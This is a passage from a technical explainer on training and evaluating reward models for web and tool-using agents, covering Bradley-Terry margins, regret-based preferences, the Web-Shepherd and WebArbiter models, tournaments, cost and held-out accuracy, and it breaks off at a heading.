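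*BaseReward* (2025), on reward models that handle images as well as text, tested a centring penalty at weights from 0 to 0.1 and left it out of its standard training. A single model that only has to rank candidates may gain little from centring, because centring can change the level of the scores without changing their order.

### Why margins are hard to read

The size of a margin partly reflects how long training ran, so a margin of 3 may not show a stronger preference than a margin of 1. Once a model ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all of its scores lowers the loss without changing any ranking. For the two links on the conference site, doubling the scores would raise the margin from 0.9 to 1.8 and lower the loss from 0.341 to 0.153. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes this to the labels, which treat the chosen action as better with probability 1. The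 formula reaches that probability only at an infinite margin.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that when a linear model can classify all its training data correctly, its weights grow roughly in proportion to log t, where t is the number of training steps, while the loss falls roughly as 1/t. A run of a million steps therefore ends with margins about twice as large as those from a run of a thousand.

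The theorem applies to a reward model if researchers train only its new last layer by plain gradient descent, because the task is then logistic regression on the difference h(s, a⁺) − h(s, a⁻). It doesn't strictly cover training the whole network, but the loss still falls as correct margins grow. Agarwal and colleagues made only one pass through their training data, which should limit how much the margins grow.

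Contradictory labels can stop the margins from growing. If a model cannot tell a group of pairs apart and one in ten of them has the opposite label, the loss for the group is lowest at P = 0.9, which is a margin of 2.2. The margin then carries information about how reliable the preference is. But a large network can often distinguish the pairs and memorise their labels, and then the margins grow again. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes probabilities that converge to 1 as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models, and adds a loss term that restrains the margins. Zhao describes another remedy from the direct training of policies, a loss that penalises any departure from a fixed target margin.

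Margins also depend on the distance between the representations of the two actions. Xie and colleagues show that the size of an update is the product of the push, 1 − P, and a factor that grows with this distance. If only the last layer is learning, one update raises the margin in proportion to the square of the distance. So if the model is equally wrong about two pairs, and the representations in one pair are half as far apart as in the other, that pair's margin grows by a quarter as much.

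The pairs that need the most care can therefore get the smallest updates. In RewardBench, a public test set for chat reward models, Xie and colleagues found the closest representations and the weakest updates in the reasoning category, where a single error can be the only difference between a right answer and a wrong one. When they weighted each pair by the inverse of the distance between its two representations, results in that category improved by more than 5%.

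The experiments used chat preferences, so the size of the effect for agents is unknown, but agent data also contain both similar and dissimilar pairs. A tool call that gives a height of 68 inches differs by one number from the correct call, which gives 70, while a click and a typed sentence have little in common. A small margin between the two tool calls could simply mean that training did little to separate their scores.

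### What a preference can reveal

Even with perfect training, a comparison within one state can reveal only certain things. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Let Q(s, a) be the chance of success if the agent takes action a in state s and then makes the best possible choices. Let V(s) be the chance of success if it also makes the best choice now. The advantage of the action is

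A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

It is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. Since V(s) is the same for both actions in a pair, it cancels:

Q(s, a⁺) − Q(s, a⁻) = A(s, a⁺) − A(s, a⁻).

On the right forum, the task might succeed 95% of the time if the agent presses "submit" and 80% if it reloads the page. After a post in the wrong forum, the task might succeed 15% of the time if the agent goes back and 0% if it carries on. The difference is 15 points in both states, so comparing the two actions' chances of success would give the same result in each. The comparison omits V(s), the chance that the task will still succeed from state s, which is the same for both actions and so cancels from the loss.

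If many people judged the same pair of actions, the share preferring each action could indicate how much the two differ in their chances of success. When each pair has only one label, the size of the gap between their scores comes from how the network generalises across pairs.

Christiano and colleagues, and most later work on learning from clips of behaviour, assumed that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that this leaves out where a clip starts and ends. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends before the car hits it, while the second shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip contains more reward, because the scrape reduces the second clip's total and the crash into the wall comes too late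 to count in the first, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible decisions. The regret of a clip is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed. If actions have predictable results, this equals

regret = V(start) − (rewards in the clip + V(end)).

Suppose an agent gets a reward of −1 for every move until it reaches a goal. Two moves towards the goal and two moves away from it both have a summed reward of −2. The regret is 0 for the moves towards the goal and 4 for the moves away, because the agent has wasted two moves and needs two more to undo them.

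The difference between summed reward and regret is even clearer for web actions. If the only reward comes at the end of the task, clicking "Call for Papers" and clicking "About" both earn no immediate reward, so a model based on summed reward would give each an equal chance of being preferred. Regret can explain a preference between them because one click leaves the agent in a better position to complete the task.

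To compare the two theories, Knox and colleagues generated 100 random decision problems in which a delivery vehicle crosses a grid of roads, coins and obstacles. For each problem and theory, they labeled pairs of three-move clips by applying the theory to the true rewards, then learned a reward function from those labels under the same theory. They then computed the best policy for the learned rewards and measured its performance on the true ones. The regret theory led to near-optimal policies in more problems than the other theory at every training set size, with or without noise in the labels. Its advantage was statistically significant at the 5% level in 86% of the comparisons.

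This experiment generated labels from each theory and used the same theory to learn from them, so it shows that regret labels would be more informative if people gave them. To test whether people do, Knox and colleagues used 1,812 preferences from 50 people who had first practised the delivery task. The average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Regret fits better, though it leaves most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

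The question annotators are asked also affects what their labels mean. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) brought people's preferences closer to either theory by showing them the relevant totals or training them to apply it. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect in only some settings. They note that the theories largely coincide in most chat training, which treats each response as a complete decision. But a click in the middle of a web task is usually followed by more decisions, so annotators' instructions should specify whether "better" refers to the immediate result or to the prospects of the whole task.

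Using regret in training would normally require an estimate of the best achievable result from every state, which is feasible on a small grid but much harder on a website. Developers may not need that estimate. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people's preferences follow regret, the usual training already produces an approximation of the advantage, which researchers commonly mistake for a reward.

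This mistake doesn't affect an agent that always takes the action with the highest score. It may affect an agent that learns to maximise the sum of its scores, because the free constant then changes how long the agent should keep going. If the penalty of 1 per move in the grid became a reward of 1, the best policy would be to avoid the goal forever.

Even after centring, summed scores can favour longer routes. If the correct action scores 0.45 at every step, a five-step route collects 2.25 and a twelve-step route collects 5.4. In a true advantage function, the best action in each state scores zero, so extra steps never add to the total. In 1,080 runs on small grid problems, Knox and colleagues found 75 in which maximising the sum of the scores and taking the top-scoring action at each step led to different performance. In 73 of those 75, they correctly predicted which method would do better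 from whether the agent could raise its total by going round in a loop.

### What would anchor the score

Training on absolute labels of success is one way to fix the level of the scores. Suppose σ(r) is the predicted chance that an attempt will succeed, and the loss is −log σ(r) if it succeeds and −log(1 − σ(r)) if it fails. Adding 3 to every score would change a prediction of 50% to 95% and sharply raise the loss on failures. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that reward models trained on labels for individual examples don't have the free constant, so developers can combine these models' scores without centring.

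Labels of "good" and "bad" for single steps, like those in *CUARewardBench*, would give the score a fixed zero between good and bad steps, but they wouldn't show how likely the task is to succeed. Going back from the wrong forum, for example, is a good step even in an attempt that is going badly. To learn the chance of success from a given state, the model needs to be trained on how attempts from that state ended. Its score will then reflect the abilities of the agents that made those attempts.

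The other way is to compare actions from different states. The margin between action a₁ in state s₁ and action a₂ in state s₂ contains c(s₁) − c(s₂), which is zero only if the two constants are equal. Enough of these comparisons to link all the states would leave a single constant for the whole model. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in comparing only responses to the same prompt, and comparisons across prompts did better in their experiments with six language models.

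*Reviving The Classics* points out that such comparisons assume a single scale of value across all prompts. For chat this is debatable, since it is unclear how to compare a good recipe with a good poem. Agents have a more natural common scale, because attempts at different tasks can be compared by how likely they are to succeed. Researchers could also generate these comparisons automatically by pairing a state from a successful attempt with one from a failed attempt. The credit assignment problem would make many of these labels wrong, so the method would need many attempts. Demonstrations alone could not supply these pairs, because every recorded state comes from an attempt meant to succeed, and nobody carried out the rejected actions to see what would happen.

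## Reward models that write a judgement before choosing

Some reward models write an assessment in ordinary language and then give a verdict. They keep the language model's last layer, which produces text. A written verdict can refer to a fixed standard, such as a list of subgoals, while a score learned from pairs has no such standard. Kim and colleagues built their web reward model, Web-Shepherd, on such a list. Zhang and colleagues' model, WebArbiter, compares two actions in writing and names the better one.

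### Scoring an action against a checklist

Web-Shepherd first writes a checklist for the task. From the user's instruction and the address of the starting page, it writes a paragraph about the main subgoals and then lists them, usually three to five. For training examples, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o write checklists from the experts' recorded actions, then added checklists for other instructions, some of them generated by a model, for a total of about 3,600. The subgoals are deliberately broad. For example, setting two filters on a shopping site counts as one subgoal, "filtering", so the agent can set them in either order.

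At each step, the model receives the checklist, the page, the agent's earlier actions and one candidate action with its stated reason. It writes a paragraph of feedback and marks each subgoal "Yes", "In Progress" or "No". A subgoal the agent completed earlier still counts as "Yes". Training uses ordinary next-word prediction on the feedback and the marks.

The marks alone would make a coarse score. If "Yes" counts as 1 and "In Progress" as 0.5, a four-item checklist allows only nine different scores, so candidates would often tie. Kim and colleagues therefore use the probabilities that the model assigns to each mark. For a checklist of L subgoals, the score is

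r = (1/L) × the sum over subgoals of [P(Yes) + 0.5 × P(In Progress)].

The GitLab task of creating a milestone has a four-item checklist in Zhang and colleagues' case study. For a click on "Project information", Web-Shepherd's marks were "Yes", "In Progress", "No" and "No". With invented probabilities that fit those marks, the calculation is:

| Subgoal | P(Yes) | P(In Progress) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
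| Go to the repository | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Find the milestone option in "Project information" | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Set the dates | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Confirm the milestone | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The values add up to 1.48, so the score is 0.37. For a click on "Issues", the mark for finding the milestone option was "No". If the "No" lowers that mark's value to 0.15 and nothing else changes, the score is about 0.30, and the agent takes the detour through "Project information".

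The checklist caused this mistake by placing the milestone option under "Project information". Web-Shepherd writes the checklist from only the instruction and a web address, so it has to guess the site's layout. Kim and colleagues report that invented checklist items, such as a filter on a site that has none, are one of the model's three most common sources of error.

Web-Shepherd writes its feedback and marks five times for each candidate and averages the scores. Kim and colleagues measured how much this helps the larger version, which has 8 billion weights. With the marks from a single output, it ranked the correct action first among five in 67.4% of states, averaged over four test sets. This rose to 79.2% using probabilities, 82.9% averaging the marks from five outputs, and 86.1% doing both.

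The score is absolute, although the data consist of chosen and rejected actions. Each action is a separate training example with its own feedback and marks, so its score doesn't depend on the alternatives, and adding a constant to every score in a state would change the loss. In the forum task, pressing "submit" on the right form would complete the checklist, while going back from the wrong forum would leave most of it at "No". "Submit" should therefore score higher than going back. Training on pairs within each state doesn't ensure this, because the two actions belong to different states.

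The score measures how much of a checklist the agent has completed, not its chance of success. An agent can complete three of four subgoals and have no way to complete the last. One subgoal makes up a third of the score on a three-item list and a fifth on a five-item list. Counting "In Progress" as 0.5 is a convention.

Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model to Critique Them All*, first trained a judge of tool calls to predict an absolute score for each call. The judge learned to imitate the distribution of scores in the training data, which limited its performance on unfamiliar tasks, so they switched to comparisons.

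### Writing out a comparison

WebArbiter receives two candidate actions and the agent's reasons for each. It summarises the current state, lists weighted criteria, compares the actions against them and gives its choice as "Response 1" or "Response 2".

Zhang and colleagues trained WebArbiter in two stages on about 30,000 pairs from the WebPRM Collection. For each of 10,000 of these pairs, OpenAI's stronger o3 model wrote criteria and a comparison ending in the labelled answer. WebArbiter learned to reproduce these texts, which taught it how to construct a judgement but could also pass on o3's biases.

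The second stage used reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs. For each pair, the main version of WebArbiter wrote seven judgements. A judgement earned +1 if its verdict matched the label and −1 if it didn't. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each reward with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation.

If five of the seven verdicts are right, the mean reward is 0.43 and the standard deviation is 0.90. The right judgements get an advantage of 0.63 and the wrong ones get −1.58, so training makes the text of the right judgements more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. If all seven verdicts agree, every advantage is zero and the pair has no effect on the model's choices. Training also applies a small penalty when the model moves far from its first-stage behaviour.

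This reward depends only on whether the verdict matches the label, so faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer still earns +1. If a valid action is wrongly labelled incorrect, a judgement that sensibly prefers it earns −1.

Zhang and colleagues publish two failures which show that the written reasoning can have little connection to the page. In one, the agent had to set the user's status on GitLab. One of WebArbiter's criteria was that the action refer to the correct element, but it approved a click on element 6780 when the right element was 6678. The candidate's stated reason fitted the task well, which probably outweighed the wrong number. The weights in that judgement add up to 110%, but this didn't affect any calculation because the weights are only text.

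In the other failure, the agent had to open the user's to-do list. WebArbiter gave the most weight to correctness and safety and chose hovering over the link instead of clicking it, but hovering did nothing. The page text doesn't record what hovering does, so the model could not check. A person can at least find the mistaken assumption by reading the judgement, but could not find it from a single number.

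WebArbiter must choose one of the two actions, even if both are bad. Its verdicts, like scores learned from pairs of actions within one state, don't show whether the attempt is going well.

### From two candidates to five

To choose among an agent's proposed actions using pairwise verdicts, Zhang and colleagues use a knockout tournament, following *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025). A program pairs the candidates at random, and the winners go on to the next round. With five candidates, the first round has two comparisons, and one candidate goes through without being compared. That leaves three candidates for the second round and two for the third. The tournament takes four comparisons in total, whereas comparing every pair would take ten.

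Suppose the correct action wins any comparison with probability p, independently of the others, and the program chooses at random who sits out. The correct action then wins the tournament with probability

(1/5 + 4p/5) × (1/3 + 2p/3) × p.

For p = 0.9, the best action has a 77% chance of winning the knockout, but only a 0.9⁴, or 66%, chance of passing the best-of-five test. The knockout chance is higher because the other candidates eliminate some of its rivals. However, a knockout finds only a winner, and the losing finalist may not be the second-best action.

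Verdicts can also contradict one another. A reward model might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In a knockout between these three actions, the one that sits out the first round always wins, so the draw alone decides which action the agent takes. If A and B meet first, for example, A wins and then loses to C. A model that gives each action one fixed score can't produce such a cycle.

The order of the two actions in the prompt can also affect the model's choice. A model that always chose "Response 1" would be right on about half of a randomly ordered test, the same as guessing. In a tournament, its choice would depend on the order of the candidates. Zhang and colleagues tell WebArbiter to ignore the order, and they vary the position of the correct action in their test. Varying the position stops a model from raising its score by favouring one position, but it doesn't measure how often a verdict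 changes when the actions are swapped.

Li and colleagues swapped the order of the pair in half of their training examples. *Open Rubric System* (2026) uses a safeguard that takes more compute, judging every pair in both orders and counting conflicting verdicts as a tie. A knockout tournament using this method would need a rule for ties.

Repeated votes can help resolve cycles. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the ranking that agrees with the most votes. Suppose the model judges each pair eight times and the votes are 8–0 for A over B, 7–1 for B over C and 5–3 for C over A. The ranking A, B, C agrees with 8 + 7 + 3 = 18 of the 24 votes, more than any other, so A is ranked above C despite the narrow vote for C.

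*Joint Consistency* (2026) contrasts knockouts with methods that score each candidate using a whole collection of verdicts. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses one such method, fitting the Bradley-Terry model to verdicts on coding agents' attempts. Its schedule reduces the number of comparisons among five candidates from ten to eight. The fitted scores are again determined only up to an added constant, so the procedure recentres them after every iteration.

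### Comparing scalar and text-writing models

Kim and colleagues trained a second version of the 3-billion-parameter Web-Shepherd on the same data with the Bradley-Terry loss. This version was less accurate, especially on WebArena, whose sites were not in the training data. They found that it made poor use of the checklist and responded weakly to progress.

This comparison used the same data and model size for both versions, but the text-writing version learned from written feedback and a mark for every subgoal, while the Bradley-Terry version learned only from which action was chosen. Some of the text-writing version's advantage may therefore come from the more detailed labels. The WebArena part of the test is also small.

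Wang and colleagues found a similar advantage in chat. They built a scalar model and a text-writing model from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using the same preference labels, and the text-writing model was much better at ranking responses. It too had help that the scalar model did not, in this case explanations written by people.

Most of that advantage disappeared when Wang and colleagues used the probability of the verdict as a reward for training a chat model. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat responses, the trained model scored 31.4% with the text-writing reward model and 30.5% with the scalar one. They attribute this partly to the written reasoning, because a model that has argued for one response is often nearly certain of its verdict, and the probability then barely reflects how much better that response is. Rewarding each response for the number of others it beat raised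 the score to 36.4%. Web-Shepherd also uses probabilities taken after written feedback, but its large gain from them suggests that they still varied in a useful way.

The evidence in favour of scalar models comes from tool calls. Li and colleagues trained text-writing judges called ToolRM, unrelated to the IBM models of the same name. Their dataset, ToolPref-Pairwise-30K, contains 30,000 pairs based on seven public collections of tool-use tasks. Five models answered the requests, and each answer received a rule-based score from 0 to 1 by comparison with a reference. A single call with the right function and three of four parameters correct scores 0.75, while an answer with the wrong number of calls scores 0. The chosen answer only has to score higher than the rejected one, so it can contain mistakes too.

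Li and colleagues considered the wrong tool calls in FC-RewardBench too easy for strong reward models, so they collected harder ones from seven leading models and built a test set of 2,983 pairs. Skywork-Reward, a scalar model with 8 billion weights, was right on 70.23% of them. Skywork-Critic, a model from the same developer that gives its verdict as text, was right on 60.31% despite having 70 billion weights. Li and colleagues conclude that scalar models may generalise better to tool use when neither kind has been trained for it.

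The two Skywork models had similar training data but differed in size and in how they were scored. A text-writing model had to choose correctly in both orders to get credit for a pair, while a scalar model only had to give the correct call the higher score. Random guessing would therefore earn 25% for a text-writing model and 50% for a scalar one. Skywork-Critic's accuracy on single verdicts would be about 80% (60.31 + 39.69/2) if it was right in exactly one order on every pair it failed, and 60.31% if it was wrong in both. The scalar model's 70.23% lies between these limits, so the result doesn't show which model judges a single pair better, only that the text-writing model's verdicts were less dependable.

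Training on the new pairs raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 57.59% to 71.87%, slightly above the best scalar model in the comparison, even though the Qwen3 model was scored under the stricter rule. This is good evidence that training on tool calls helps, but Li and colleagues did not train a scalar model on the same pairs, so their results don't show whether one would have improved as much.

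Other experiments isolate the effect of writing before the verdict. *Reward Reasoning Model* compares judges that write out their reasoning with judges that give only a verdict, using the same base models and training data. With 7 billion parameters, the judge that wrote out its reasoning scored higher on RewardBench's reasoning questions (90.0% against 79.5%) but lower on its safety questions (80.7% against 85.5%), and its overall accuracy was two points higher. For web actions, Zhang and colleagues found that training on o3's reasoning for the 10,000 pairs, instead of on the answers alone, raised average pairwise accuracy only from 82.5% to 83.2%, but raised best-of-five accuracy from 54.0% to 60.3%.

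Written reasoning seems most useful when a verdict depends on several steps, such as converting a height into inches and comparing the result with the call. None of these experiments gives a scalar model and a text-writing model equally detailed labels, so it is uncertain how much written reasoning helps in judging agents' actions.

### Cost per judgement

A scalar model processes each candidate once and writes nothing, so five candidates require five passes. Web-Shepherd writes five short assessments for each of five candidates, or 25. WebArbiter's knockout tournament requires four longer judgements, or eight if it compares each pair in both orders, and each round can start only after the previous one finishes.

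Kim and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the 3-billion-weight Web-Shepherd cost $4.67 per 1,000 test instances on a rented graphics processor, compared with $43.57 for prompted GPT-4o-mini and $435.74 for prompted GPT-4o. An instance averaged 81,287 tokens (words or parts of words) of input and 1,953 of output. The tenfold saving over GPT-4o-mini looks too large, because at OpenAI's launch prices for that model, $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, 1,000 instances would cost $13.36, about three times as much as Web-Shepherd.

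A scalar model writes no judgement, but it would save less computation than one might expect, because it still has to process the page and the input is much longer than the output. Writing is slower per token than reading, though, because a language model generates tokens one at a time, so long judgements can delay every step of a task.

Training can shorten the judgements. When Li and colleagues used their judge to criticise tool calls for another model to correct, training reduced the judge's average output from 3,211 tokens to 1,111, and the corrected calls were two points more accurate. But shorter judgements can be worse. When they left the evaluation criteria out of the training prompts, the judge's average output fell from 1,204 tokens to 694, and its accuracy on their test set fell from 71.87% to 68.69%.

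## What accuracy on training pairs and held-out pairs shows

Training on pairs doesn't fix the overall level of a reward model's scores, and the gaps between scores grow as training continues, so raw scores are a poor guide to the model's quality. Zhao recommends evaluating a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its effect in use. Papers on agents usually emphasize pairwise accuracy, which can be used for both scalar and text-writing models. But the same accuracy can mean very different things depending on which pairs were used to measure it.

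### Accuracy on the training pairs

High accuracy on the training pairs shows that the model can separate the chosen actions from the rejected ones in those pairs. It may do so by evaluating the actions, memorizing the labels or using a cue that happens to correlate with the labels.

These models could realistically memorize their training pairs, because they have billions of weights and are trained on each pair several times. Kim and colleagues trained Web-Shepherd for three passes through its data. In the first stage of WebArbiter's training, Zhang and colleagues made five passes through 10,000 pairs.

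The most obvious cue is who wrote the action. In the WebPRM Collection, the explanations for the two actions in a pair come from different sources, so a reward model that could recognise the two styles might rank most pairs correctly without reading the page.

Very high training accuracy is suspicious when some labels are faulty. Automatic rules cannot guarantee that every rejected action is wrong, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge about their own rules. Suppose that in 30 of every 100 training pairs, the rejected action is also valid. If the two actions in each of those pairs are equally good, a model that judges actions only on merit will agree with about half of those labels and score about 85% overall. A model that scores 99% on the same pairs must be using something besides merit.

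Reported training accuracy is sometimes closer to held-out accuracy, because training software often scores each batch of pairs just before the model learns from it. In a single pass through the data, such as Agarwal and colleagues made, every pair is still new to the model when it is scored. To find out how much the model has memorised, a developer has to score the training pairs again after training ends.

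### Reading the two accuracies together

Held-out accuracy shows whether a reward model can also separate preferred from rejected actions in new pairs made in the same way. A model that scores 97% on its training pairs and 94% on held-out pairs has learned something general, but that could be how to judge an action or how to recognise an expert's style, since either would work on the held-out pairs.

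If a reward model scores 97% on its training pairs and 60% on held-out pairs, it has mostly memorised its data or relied on a cue that the held-out pairs lack. More varied pairs or fewer passes over the training data may help. Held-out accuracy matters more than the gap, though. A model that scores 97% in training and 80% on held-out pairs ranks new pairs better than one that scores 75% and 74%.

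Low accuracy on both training pairs and held-out pairs, such as 64% and 62%, means that the model cannot reliably pick the better action even in the pairs it trained on. The model may be too small, or its labels may contradict one another. Its input may also lack the necessary information, as when WebArbiter had only a page's text from which to predict what hovering over a link would do. Whether accuracy is low depends on the labels. If an ideal judge would score 85%, then 80% is a good result.

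A model can also score lower on its training pairs than on held-out ones, usually because the held-out pairs are cleaner or easier. This could happen with WebPRMBench, where reviewers removed valid actions from the rejected side by hand, while only automatic rules had checked the training pairs.

### When loss and accuracy diverge

Accuracy depends only on whether each margin is positive, while the loss also depends on its size. For example, early in training, eight of ten held-out pairs might have a margin of 1 and two a margin of −0.5, so accuracy is 80% and the average loss is 0.45. Later, nine might have a margin of 4 and one a margin of −6. Accuracy has then risen to 90%, but the average loss has also risen, to 0.62, almost all of it from the one confident mistake.

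The loss can also fall without changing accuracy, if the model only widens margins that were already positive. A developer who needs only rankings can reasonably keep the version with the highest held-out accuracy, even if its loss has started to rise. If the scores will be used as probabilities, loss is the better measure because it penalises confident mistakes.

Loss and accuracy can also diverge in reward models that write out their judgements. In WebArbiter's first stage, the loss counts every word of the judgement the model learns to reproduce, and the verdict is only the last few words. The loss can therefore fall because the model has learned the phrasing of o3, which wrote the examples, even if its choices haven't improved.

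### What "held out" should mean

Holding out random pairs, the simplest method, leaks information from training pairs to held-out pairs of the same task, because several pairs share each state and its correct action. Suppose a state has three pairs and a developer holds out one pair in ten at random. If one of the three is held out, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the other two is in the training data. The model has then already learned which action is chosen in that state, so it can get the held-out pair right without comparing the two actions.

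Answers also leak from one step to another. Each record includes the agent's earlier actions, which in a demonstration are the correct ones. For example, the record for the conference website states that the agent searched for "ICLR" and clicked on the homepage. If this record is in the training set and the pair for the first step is in the test set, the training data contains the answer to the test pair. The human-recorded tasks in the WebPRM Collection have about 36 pairs each, so splitting the pairs at random would create many such cases.

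Holding out whole tasks prevents both kinds of leak, but the model may still have been trained on the same website, with the same menus and button names. A stricter test uses new websites, and an even stricter one uses new domains, such as office software after training on shopping and travel sites. Mind2Web's test data has separate parts for new tasks, new websites and new domains, which supply 142, 148 and 417 of the states in WebPRMBench.

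On these three parts, Kim and colleagues found that the larger Web-Shepherd ranked the correct action first among five in 82.4%, 80.4% and 85.9% of states. Accuracy didn't fall as the websites became less familiar. The model may have learned to judge actions on any site, or it may have relied on something common to all three parts. In each, the correct actions came from human demonstrators and the wrong ones from three language models, at least two of which had also supplied wrong actions for training.

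Distinguishing these explanations requires test pairs whose actions come from different sources than those in the training pairs, including different models for the wrong actions. A split by website can't do this. Agarwal and colleagues partly did it for tool calls, using a different source of requests and a wider set of models for the test than for training. The two sets of models probably overlap, though, since both include models with 0.5 billion weights.

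*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) demonstrates the problem with a small artificial task. The reward model has to pick the odd one out of five foods, four of which belong to the same category. If it trains only on sets with four fruits, it can learn to prefer whatever is not a fruit. That rule works on every new set with four fruits, but it can't pick out a vegetable from four desserts. Models trained this way did well on the category they were trained on, but on other categories they often did no better than the 20% expected from guessing. Adding unlabelled examples from the new categories to the training data led the models to learn the correct rule.

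### WebArbiter on familiar and unfamiliar sites

Zhang and colleagues report WebArbiter's accuracy only on test pairs, so it is unclear how much of its training data it memorised. The training pairs come from websites in Mind2Web, so the 707 Mind2Web states in the test set are new but similar to the training data. The states from WebArena, AssistantBench and WorkArena are less similar, and their correct actions come from agents' successful attempts.

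Zhang and colleagues trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B, in eight ways to see which parts of the training mattered. In the table, "criteria" are the weighted standards that WebArbiter writes before comparing two actions. All figures are pairwise accuracies in per cent.

| Training | Mind2Web | WebArena | AssistantBench | WorkArena | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 74.9 | 84.2 | 77.6 | 78.6 |
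| Reinforcement learning only | 96.2 | 71.1 | 72.4 | 74.9 | 78.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with criteria | 96.2 | 77.8 | 80.1 | 82.4 | 84.1 |
| Reasoning without criteria, then reinforcement learning | 98.5 | 74.6 | 77.2 | 79.1 | 82.3 |
| Reasoning with criteria, then reinforcement learning (WebArbiter) | 97.1 | 88.4 | 89.2 | 82.1 | 89.2 |
| Answers only, 10,000 pairs | 84.5 | 82.2 | 82.5 | 80.6 | 82.5 |
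| Reasoning with criteria, 10,000 pairs | 85.2 | 83.1 | 83.0 | 81.4 | 83.2 |
| Answers only, all pairs | 85.1 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 79.6 | 82.0 |
| Reasoning with criteria, then answers | 87.4 | 81.6 | 83.3 | 81.1 | 83.4 |

Reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy on Mind2Web by 18.4 points but lowered it on WebArena, WorkArena and AssistantBench. Chance might explain the small drops on WebArena and WorkArena, and AssistantBench has only 30 states, but none of the large gain on Mind2Web transferred to these benchmarks.

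The choice of average can hide this. The table's mean weights the four sources equally, and by that measure reinforcement learning alone did not improve accuracy. (The paper reports means of 77.6% and 78.2% for the first two rows, but the four columns average 78.6% in both.) If every state counted equally, the 707 Mind2Web states would dominate the average, and reinforcement learning alone would raise accuracy from 77.4% to 87.3%.

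The model with the highest accuracy on Mind2Web, 98.5%, was trained first on reasoning without criteria and then with reinforcement learning. On WebArena it scored 74.6%, about the same as the untrained model. A developer choosing by accuracy on familiar pairs would have picked it over WebArbiter, which scored 1.4 points lower on Mind2Web but 13.8 points higher on WebArena.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that written criteria help a model judge unfamiliar sites, and the table supports this. Adding criteria to reinforcement learning made no difference on Mind2Web but added 6.7 to 7.7 points on each of the other sources. Their explanation is that, without criteria, a model tends to justify whichever action looks plausible. The comparison doesn't test that explanation directly.

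Adding more pairs of the same kind had little effect on accuracy. Training on the answers to all of the roughly 30,000 pairs, instead of 10,000, raised accuracy on Mind2Web from 84.5% to 85.1% and slightly lowered it on WebArena.

WebArbiter's advantage over general models is also concentrated on Mind2Web. GPT-5, prompted to compare the same pairs without special training, scored 16.2 points below WebArbiter on Mind2Web, 3.6 below on WebArena and 1.0 below on WorkArena. GPT-4o scored 2.2 points above WebArbiter on WorkArena. All six large general models scored between 80% and 82% on Mind2Web, so WebArbiter's extra accuracy there probably comes partly from learning the demonstrators' habits, which a general model has no access to.

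The 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of WebArbiter built on the newer Qwen3 models scored 98.6% and 98.3% on Mind2Web, but 76.7% and 86.7% on WorkArena. Accuracy on Mind2Web pairs therefore no longer separates the best of these models from one another.

### Web-Shepherd's results on two tests

Web-Shepherd was also trained on Mind2Web sites. In Zhang and colleagues' test, its larger version had a pairwise accuracy of 86.7% on Mind2Web, 68.3% on WebArena, 55.9% on AssistantBench and 54.6% on WorkArena. The last two are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

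The WebArena figure is surprising because the same model ranked the correct action first among five in 95.7% of WebArena states in WebRewardBench, Kim and colleagues' own test. Its pairwise accuracy there must have been at least as high, because ranking the correct action first gets all four pairs right.

The two tests built their WebArena parts differently:

| | WebRewardBench | WebPRMBench |
|---|---|---|
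| States | 69 | 201 |
| Source of correct actions | Human demonstrations | Agents' successful attempts, checked and shortened |
| Explanations of correct actions | Written afterwards by language models | The agents' own, with missing ones filled in |
| Source of wrong actions | 3 models | 10 models |
| Web-Shepherd-8B ranks correct action first | 95.7% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o ranks correct action first | 53.6% | 66.7% |

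WebRewardBench was built in the same way as Kim and colleagues' training data, and some of the same models produced the wrong actions. If Web-Shepherd had learned to recognise human actions or the explanations that accompany them, it would do very well on WebRewardBench and much worse on WebPRMBench, where agents produced both the right and wrong actions. The results fit this explanation, but neither paper tests it.

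Other differences could contribute to the gap. WebRewardBench supplies a reference checklist for each task, but this can't explain much of the gap, because Web-Shepherd still scored 94.2% with checklists it wrote itself. It's also unlikely that Zhang and colleagues ran the model badly, because its results in the two tests are close on Mind2Web states, where the pairs are similar, and diverge where the pairs differ. Each test has 707 Mind2Web states. The model ranked the correct action first on 77.4% of them in Kim and colleagues' test, using its own checklists, and on 73.7% in Zhang and colleagues' test.

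GPT-4o shows the reverse pattern, but the two benchmarks tested it differently. In WebRewardBench it graded each action separately against a checklist, while in WebPRMBench it compared two actions directly. The format can affect accuracy a lot. When Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to rate WebArena actions from 1 to 5 without a checklist, it ranked the correct action first in only 5.8% of states, below the 20% expected from guessing. Ties between ratings probably explain most of this shortfall.

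### Testing for shortcuts

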